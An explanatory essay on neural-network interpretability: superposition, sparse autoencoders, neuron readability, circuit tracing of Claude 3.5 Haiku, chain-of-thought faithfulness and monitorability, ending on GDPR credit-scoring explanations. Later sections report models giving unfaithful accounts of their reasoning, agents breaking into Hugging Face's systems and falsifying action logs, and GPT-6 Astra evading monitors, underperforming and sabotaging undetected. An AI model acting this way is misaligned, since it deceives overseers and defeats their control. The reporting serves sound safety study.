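Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Suppose each of the three features occurs independently in 1% of inputs. About 3% of inputs then contain at least one feature, but only about 0.03% contain two or more. So when an input contains any of the features, the network reads it correctly about 99% of the time.

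*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example of two neurons representing five concepts. Spaced evenly, the concepts are 72° apart, and activating one gives each of its neighbours a reading of 0.31, which a threshold at zero does not remove. Collisions are also worse. If both neighbours of an absent concept are present, each gets a reading of only 0.19, while the absent concept gets 0.62. In the article's example, "dog" and "heart" together might register as "apple". A layer with thousands of neurons has much more room for concepts because it has a huge number of directions nearly at right angles to one another.

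The example also explains why researchers who believed in superposition stopped trying to interpret single neurons. Turning all three directions by the same angle leaves every reading unchanged, but x and y then respond to different mixtures of A, B and C. Nothing in training favors one angle over another, so which features share a neuron would be an accident, and studying the neuron would reveal little about how the network works.

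But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways a neuron can come to have several meanings. In the simplest, a network has two features and two neurons, but the features' directions lie at 45° to the neurons' directions. Both neurons therefore respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

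### Separating the features again

If features share neurons, a researcher needs some way to separate them. Since 2023 the main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer at every token. If the layer has 512 neurons, each record is a list of 512 numbers.
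2. The autoencoder turns each record into a much longer list of feature strengths. It uses a function such as max(0, z), so most of the strengths can be exactly 0.
3. Each feature has a direction, which is another list of 512 numbers. The autoencoder multiplies every direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results and a constant, to rebuild the original record.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce an error with two parts. One measures how far the rebuilt record is from the original, and the other is a penalty that grows with the feature strengths.
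5. A person or a language model looks at the passages where a feature is strongest and names what they have in common.

The penalty matters because different combinations of features can produce exactly the same record. In the example with three features, x = 1, y = 0 could come from A at strength 1, or from A at 1.5 with B and C at 0.5 each, since the extra amounts cancel out. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty selects A alone. This is the right choice only if the model uses few features at a time.

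Early results were encouraging. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained autoencoders with about 2,000 to 100,000 features on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One feature represented God. A rater scored how well neurons and features could be explained, on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which, according to Cammarata, meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Researchers later applied autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that nobody had noticed among its neurons.

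Larger models were harder to read. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview, says the optimism had faded by 2024–25. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. Features that had looked precise turned out to be vague: a "God" feature might respond to any faintly religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Simpler methods usually did as well as the features at practical jobs such as lie detection.

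Autoencoders also lose part of what the model computes. Researchers can measure the loss by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and letting the model continue. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this with one autoencoder in one layer usually makes a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Following a calculation through the model requires autoencoders in several layers, which may increase the loss.

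Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network and is now at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true to him, though the damage is hard to convert into computing power. Newer autoencoders may do better than those of 2024. But an autoencoder only approximates the model, and it could leave out what researchers are looking for.

### A neuron for V shapes

Cammarata published his essay on 15 October 2026. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, so his employer stands to gain if he is right. He describes reopening the grid of cat and car images, which he had seen hundreds of times, and asking for the first time what single thing they might show. *I Can See Everything*, a long response to the essay, quotes his conclusion that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron".

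The neuron responds to a cat's face and to the front of a car seen at an angle, both of which narrow to a point. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

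The pool table and the bullet train are better evidence than the cats and cars, because Cammarata was already trying to explain the cats and cars. A neuron that simply stored "cat" and "car" would not be expected to respond to a pool table. But these are only a few selected pictures. A stronger test would be to collect pictures of many V-shaped and round objects without checking the neuron's responses, then count how often it responds to each kind. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred similar neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

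He also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there so that later neurons could read it back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

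His most direct evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He made architectural changes that researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, these changes should not have helped, because the new version had no more neurons.

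Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, he found neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. Superposition would suggest more neurons that combined unrelated concepts. He judged the neurons' meanings himself, so people with no stake in the results need to check them.

The arithmetic of the three directions still holds, and a network can store features that way. Cammarata claims that large networks do so rarely enough for researchers to ignore it.

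### How a neuron acquires several meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern begins to detect related ones, which can lead to others in turn. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". The finished neuron might seem to detect two unrelated things, but someone who followed its training could see how one led to the other.

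In another language model he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. A translation of the Bengali also suggested a link to "pr".

Knowing one of a neuron's meanings helps in finding the others under recursive generalization, where every meaning grew out of an earlier one, but not under superposition. Cammarata writes that "Polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", because calling a neuron polysemantic means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet. Humphreys similarly defined opacity as a relation between a system and a person at a particular time.

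### The 90% figure

Cammarata's most widely quoted result concerns Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron can have a positive or a negative activation, and he counts these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

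Press reports and *I Can See Everything* compare this with a figure of 1.7% from 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI. As *I Can See Everything* points out, the two are not like for like. A third figure, from Hindustan Times, helps to separate the causes of the change:

| Model | Year of study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons interpretable by their most generous measure | 1.7% |
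| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so better tools and a different standard must account for the rise from 1.7% to 70%. The figures do not show how much each contributed. Sampling error is small by comparison, at about four percentage points either way for 500 neurons.

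Deciding whether a neuron has "one main job" takes a lot of judgement. Cammarata says the share of neurons that qualify depends on where the auditors set the threshold for weak activations, which tend to bring in related topics. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. His tools also mistakenly listed unrelated jobs for this neuron because they analysed only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. He asks readers to treat the percentage as a rough guide and says that early reviewers wanted a number.

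### How many neurons a model uses at once

In November 2026 Cammarata's colleague Curt Tigges and others released a technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. To test how few neurons a model needs, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer at each token, set the rest to zero and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

Tigges and his co-authors tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative sub-networks. Another sub-network, the shared expert, processes every token, and they left it unchanged. In the experts the router chose, they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%), and the prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

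An outside group repeated the test on 23 models. As inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%, but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
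| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In the model Tigges and his co-authors used, the share rises from 7.8% to about 18% when the shared expert is included. If all neurons are ranked together instead of layer by layer, the model needs 12%.

The results in the group's first post on the forum LessWrong bear on how much a person would have to read. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, reading the 286,000 labels needed for a single token, at ten seconds each, would take 33 days without a break. The post does not test whether 90% of neurons have one main job, but the group says it will do that next.

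That is probably too pessimistic for many purposes. A researcher explaining why a model produced one word rather than another may not need every neuron that contributes to its general accuracy. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that small circuits of neurons can be used to explain an output faithfully, meaning that the explanation describes the process that actually produced it. Cammarata also expects AI agents, not people, to do most of the reading.

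### Readable neurons and understood computations

In the nine-parameter network that checks whether a and b differ, both middle neurons are easy to label. One counts the inputs that are 1, and the other is active only if both are 1. Changing the last weight from −2 to −1 makes the network compute a different rule, but the two neurons and their labels stay the same. A reader needs the connections as well as the labels to know what a network does.

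Cammarata and his former colleagues recognised this long before his essay. *Curve Detectors* describes a path to completely reverse engineering a network if every neuron is meaningful and the connections between neurons form meaningful circuits. Olah later raised the same problem for features. In *The Next Five Hurdles*, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, he asked how researchers could use understandable pieces of a very large model to understand the whole.

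IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. He accepts that researchers may be able to understand some of what a neuron does but thinks it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times reports an example in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

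The example is deliberately absurd, but it illustrates a real gap. Checking each neuron separately does not test how neurons act in pairs, and the largest Gemma 3 model, with about 1.3 million neurons, has nearly 900 billion pairs. If 2–4% of that model's poles were not understood, as in Qwen3-32B, more than 50,000 poles would also remain unexplained.

Cammarata partly answers this by comparing the work to a crossword, in which each solved entry limits what the neighbouring ones can be, so a wrong label should eventually clash with the labels around it. He also finds that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He no longer thinks of a neuron mainly as an object detector. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that he now thinks of neurons "more as control flow", and that the better question is what a neuron lets through and keeps out. To answer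 that, a researcher has to study the connections. Cammarata himself labels as highly speculative the idea that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs.

If others confirm his result, it would still remove a serious obstacle. Under superposition, researchers had to replace the network with an approximation before they could begin studying it. If most neurons have one main function, researchers can study the network itself, as Nanda and colleagues did with the addition network. They would then need to work out the circuits.

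### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists reported scanning a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis method common at the time found spots of apparent brain activity. A scanner takes readings at many points, and some will look active by chance. With 100,000 points and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm at each, about 100 will look active even with no brain activity.

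*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a paper from December 2025, argues that interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random. These networks are untrained, so they have learned nothing for an explanation to describe. The paper proposes that researchers treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is, rather than accepting it because it makes sense.

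An autoencoder can find features in a random network because even random parameters turn similar inputs into similar activations. If the word "Paris" always produces much the same activations, an autoencoder can find a "Paris" feature in a network that has learned nothing about Paris. A commenter in the discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* makes this point about a separate study of random transformers, saying that autoencoders may learn features of the data rather than of the model. The commenter considers that study's results valid but partly a product of the automatic method that named the features.

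The same danger applies to labels for neurons. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, parts of racing bicycles, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. These all come from Italy, and the example is meant to show that a seemingly random mixture can have a hidden theme. It also shows how easily a clever reader, or a language model with wide general knowledge, might find a theme in an accidental list. To tell a real theme from an invented one, a researcher could check whether the neuron also responds to Italian spectacles and ignores French cars.

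Two controls would make the 90% figure more informative. Auditors could run the same procedure on an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B. They could also give their labelling tool random mixes of passages from many different neurons and count how often it reports one main job. If it did so for half of these made-up neurons, a score of 90% for the real ones would mean much less.

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation of the addition network by removing the five frequencies, and the network lost its ability to add. An untrained network could not pass this test, because its answers are no better than chance before anything is removed.

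### Concepts without names

A neuron can respond to one clear thing that no single word describes. Cammarata found one in a language model that responds to the feeling of being proved right when something cheap outperforms an expensive rival. Neurons for such feelings and social cues are among the most common he and his colleagues have found. When he can't work out what a neuron responds to, it often helps to ask how he would describe it without using groups of nouns.

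Some concepts in a trained network may have no description that people would recognize from everyday experience, because no human has ever thought of them. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself rather than from human games, so it could develop concepts that chess players had no words for.

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested whether people could learn these ideas anyway, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an account of her work in MIT Technology Review. Kim drew on the teaching theory of the "zone of proximal development", the range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone. She had grandmasters solve puzzles based on board positions that illustrated AlphaZero's concepts, without explaining the concepts in words.

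The grandmasters got better at the puzzles. Their comments suggested that they had some explicit understanding of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it was hard to judge how complete that understanding was. This counts against the strong version of Burrell's mismatch, in which people cannot understand any explanation of how a model reasons. The evidence is limited because the grandmasters were among the best players in the world and had spent their lives studying the same game as AlphaZero.

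The method may not transfer to other fields. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but thinks new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

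It is also hard to tell what the grandmasters learned. Their puzzle scores are the same kind of evidence Ashby's experimenter collected from a sealed box. A player who chooses the right moves may have grasped AlphaZero's concept, or may have formed a different one that leads to the same moves in the positions Kim chose.

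## A language model's account of its own arithmetic

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can give a fluent reply when asked how it reached an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared one such reply with the model's internal computation. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024, and the question was 36 + 59.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Haiku gave the right answer, 95, but then described a method that did not match the calculation the researchers had traced.

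### How the researchers traced a calculation

Haiku is a transformer, like the small addition network, but with many more layers of attention and neurons. The researchers considered the neurons too polysemantic to follow one by one, so they built a substitute that was easier to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

1. Train a second network, the replacement model, to do the work of Haiku's neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the neuron layers will output instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
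2. Run Haiku on one prompt and correct the replacement until the two match. The researchers copy Haiku's attention patterns, which fix how much each token draws on the earlier ones, and add an error term wherever the features fall short.
3. Draw an attribution graph. Its points are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each point contributes to the later ones.
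4. Remove the points and arrows that hardly affect the output, and group features with similar roles by hand.
5. Go back to Haiku itself, strengthen or suppress a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The arrows are simple arithmetic. Suppose a feature for "ends in 6" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 towards some later feature. It contributes 0.8. If a feature for "ends in 9" contributes another 0.9, the later feature receives 1.7. With a threshold of 1.2, it becomes active when both numbers are present and stays at 0 when only one is. (These numbers are invented, but the features in the replacement model do add up their inputs and apply a threshold.)

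After step 2, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, because the error terms force the match. The match is therefore no evidence that the replacement uses the same method as Haiku, and that evidence has to come from step 5.

Haiku correctly completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which then helped to produce "Austin". To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this swap should not have produced "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku probably used some memorisation as well as the two-step reasoning.

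### Two routes to 95

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two main parallel routes. The first estimated the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size fed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which fed another for "the sum is near 92". The second used only the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" fed a feature for that pair, which fed another for "the sum ends in 5".

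The model needs both routes to get the answer. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate of 92 is enough to choose 95, which is 3 away, over 85, which is 7 away. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a route of medium precision, which narrows the estimate further.

The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a table. Haiku has memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have. It needs this intermediate step because one feature cannot recognise every pair that adds up to, say, 5 without also responding to other sums. Each number adds a fixed amount to the feature's total, whatever the other number is. The 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 totals together therefore equal the 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 totals together, since both contain the same four contributions. If the first two totals are above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too, so the feature would also respond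 to a sum of 4 or 6. The nine-parameter network that checks whether a and b differ needs its middle units for a similar reason.

The last-digit route works like addition on a clock with ten hours, where 6 + 9 gives 5. Ameisen and colleagues mention parallel work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers using components that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. These components are consistent with a version of the Clock method that Nanda and colleagues found, in which the model does a separate calculation on each clock.

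Two-digit addition also has few enough cases to check every one. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. They needed the plots because they had mislabelled several features when working from ordinary text alone. For example, they had taken the feature for the pair 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums that end in 5.

That feature is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a list of academic references, it helped Haiku predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. How the model recognised that it should add, without being asked to, is still an open problem.

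### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Their graph of how Haiku reached the answer in this conversation contained the same features as before, including the table entry and the rough estimate, but no step that carried a 1.

The most striking intervention does not settle which description is right. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. But someone who adds 39 and 59 by carrying also gets 98. (Suppressing the 9 gave 91, when 6 and 6 would have given 92, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits.)

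Suppressing parts of Haiku's computation distinguishes its method from the school method. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the units, because the 1 carried from the units raises the sum of 3 and 5 from 8 to 9. In Haiku, suppressing the last digits shut down the last-digit route but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough sizes did the reverse. The two routes were largely independent, which would not be possible if Haiku had been carrying the 1.

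A model can add correctly and describe its method wrongly because training adjusts its parameters to predict text. Any internal method that produces 95 is enough to predict the number after "36+59=", and the model learned this one. To predict what follows a question about how somebody added two numbers, the model needs to produce what people write in answer, which is a description of carrying. No step in training compares that description with the activations that produced the sum. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes, one for doing the sum and one for imitating explanations of it.

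Haiku's explanation is plausible. It is a sound argument that the answer is 95, and a child could use the same method to add other numbers. But it isn't faithful, because it doesn't describe the process that produced the 95. A faithful explanation would be something like "the total was in the low nineties, and a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5", which many readers would find less convincing.

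The kind of explanation someone needs depends on what they want to do with it. The school method is enough for a pupil who wants to know why 36 + 59 is 95. Someone who wants to predict when Haiku will fail needs the faithful account, because a forgotten carry produces only 85, while a poor estimate could just as easily produce 105. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense tests how plausible it is, so an unfaithful explanation can pass every time.

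### How often the tracing works

The sum is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model did.

The replacement model leaves out much of the rest. Its predictions for Haiku's neuron layers have an average error of about 22%, on a scale where 100% means capturing nothing useful. Error terms make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them. In one case, Haiku refused a request for malicious software that the user had disguised by scrambling the spelling. Nearly all the points on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

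Ameisen and colleagues also tried the replacement without corrections, on a smaller model with 18 layers. They used only words that the model had predicted correctly but without great confidence. The replacement's top choice matched the model's in half of these cases.

A more basic gap is that the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. The researchers asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature on the text just after that letter. It did not show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right answer, which is the interesting part. Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a calculation can depend on one feature having switched another off.

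The team chose its labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions, so it could not adjust them to fit the results. The graphs' predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change, but the errors grew over later layers. Haiku's parameters are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the tracing on the same model.

Because of these limits, the model could have carried when adding 36 + 59 even though the graph shows no carrying. A weak carrying route could be hidden in the error terms, but the interventions make it unlikely that the answer depended mainly on it.

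Ameisen and colleagues also built graphs directly from neurons, after setting the weakly active ones to zero, and say these graphs can still be useful. But the replacement's features did better on all their measures. They made this comparison using older labelling tools, more than a year before Cammarata argued that neurons are mostly readable.

### When the model writes its working first

Haiku explained the sum after it had answered, so its explanation couldn't have affected the answer. Many newer models first write a chain of thought, text that serves as their working. A model produces one token at a time and takes in everything it has already written, so a number in the working can affect the answer. This gives the working a better chance of being a faithful explanation.

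The text can still mislead, since only one of the three chains of thought that Lindsey and colleagues traced was faithful. In that one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it would use the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it did.

In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so its answer was apparently a guess.

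The third used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The final step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed that Haiku divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine it had calculated. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, explains that the model started from the final number and then found steps that led to it. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.8.

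The third chain reads like an ordinary calculation in the usual order. The researchers confirmed what was going on by changing the user's suggested answer, a test that doesn't require access to the model's parameters. Each time, the working for the cosine changed to end at the new suggestion. When they did the same with the square root, Haiku kept arriving at 8 as the root of 64, though with some second-guessing.

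### Testing for influences the model leaves out

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the same idea on a larger scale to two models that write long chains of thought, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark from the user. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%.

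*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a simple version of the test:

1. Give the model a question and record its answer, say A.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, say C, and ask again with an extra sentence at the start: a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, read its chain of thought. If it answers anything else, leave the question out.

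Step 2 excludes the model's original answer because a model that was going to say C anyway would show no sign of being influenced. Some switches can still happen by chance. Suppose that, without a hint, a model changes its answer on 9 of 100 questions when asked again, and the changes spread evenly over three other options. About 3 would then land on the professor's choice by chance. If 30 answers switch to that option when the hint is present, about 3 of them were not influenced by it, so their chains of thought have no influence to mention. Those 3 make a perfect score impossible, but they are far too few to explain a score of 25%.

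The same paper objects to what researchers conclude from this test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to look for arguments for C, and the arguments it writes down then lead it to answer C. The text describes part of the real process but leaves out how it began. Checking only whether the text mentions the hint can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may mention the professor's opinion without being influenced by it. The paper's experiments used models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest models, but this argument doesn't depend on size.

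The point about the word "faithful" is fair, but it is less helpful to an auditor. If a lender's model writes three good reasons for refusing a loan and omits the remark that made it look for reasons to refuse, the auditor needs to know about the remark. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests and surveys this research, credits earlier work with a separate term for this, monitorability. A model can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors, and the difficulty varies sharply between model families.

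In an older kind of test, researchers cut the chain short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If they change a model's "6 + 9 = 15" to "6 + 9 = 16" and it still answers 95, the written sum probably did not produce the answer. *Lie to Me* reports that such tests on earlier Claude models gave different results for different tasks, so faithfulness is not a fixed property of a model. It also cites a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training, but the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

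### Why long tasks are harder to hide

The case for reading chains of thought is strongest for tasks that a model cannot do without them. Haiku needed only a single pass through its layers to add 36 and 59, or to name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It didn't need to write anything down, so its written account could differ from what it did. But a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before it has to produce a token. For a task that needs hundreds of dependent steps, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. That text has to contain the information the model needs, though not always in a form that people can follow.

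OpenAI's results fit this argument. The company built 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. According to a summary by the consultancy Winsome Marketing, monitors that read chains of thought did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI judged its models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, the company has also used such monitoring to reduce misbehaviour in its own models.

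The hint experiments are close to the worst case for this kind of monitoring. A model can adopt an answer attributed to a professor without writing out any steps, so it doesn't have to mention the hint. It is more likely to need written steps when planning a long sequence of actions on a computer, and investigators have already had to rely on what models wrote during such tasks.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged,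 and on about 1,300 transcripts of their actions with the raw chains of thought. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The caution is warranted, because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test. The investigators also could not question the main model involved, and a small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions, though METR saw only small-scale cases. The agents showed no similar interest in altering their chains of thought, which makes those the better evidence of motive. METR doesn't know why the agents left them alone, but suggests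 that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on chains of thought may have played a part.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to a passage from its technical documentation quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes another passage in which OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" and says it holds for most output lengths.

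Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Forkast, another news site, reports a score of 60.9% for this, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can change its written reasoning on request can more easily leave things out of it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

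OpenAI gives several reasons not to read too much into this. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was told to do so, and in other tests it broke security and safety rules less often than its predecessor. The company also found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. It therefore thinks the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks", meaning those that need little written reasoning. This repeats the argument from long tasks, which is reasonable as long as difficult work still requires reasoning in readable text. But instructions to evade can't explain the whole change, because OpenAI's standard evaluations also showed lower monitorability.

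Astra's design may weaken the argument. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as a looped transformer. Such a model can send its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can take more steps that don't appear in its output. Forkast says this design makes Astra's reasoning less legible. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were more cautious about Astra itself, but they feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until models' reasoning was entirely hidden. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning. In mid-2025, Pachocki had co-signed a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

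OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Attribution graphs are one candidate. Researchers used them to expose the invented cosine, but they knew beforehand what they were looking for. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed the problem.

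## Credit and sentencing scores: explaining a decision to the person affected

Researchers draw attribution graphs mainly for other researchers. Someone who has lost out because of an automated score wants only to know what counted against them and whether it was right. Courts in Europe and in the US state of Wisconsin have had to decide how much explanation such a person can demand when a company keeps its scoring method secret.

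### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, called CK in the court papers, had a good credit score, according to recent-ecl's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so it was hard to understand why she was refused.

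The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had calculated her score from certain socio-demographic data, all weighted equally. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, an Austrian federal court found in October 2019 that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at its prediction. For example, if the data included her age and address, she couldn't tell from the equal weights whether her age had raised or lowered her score, or by how much.

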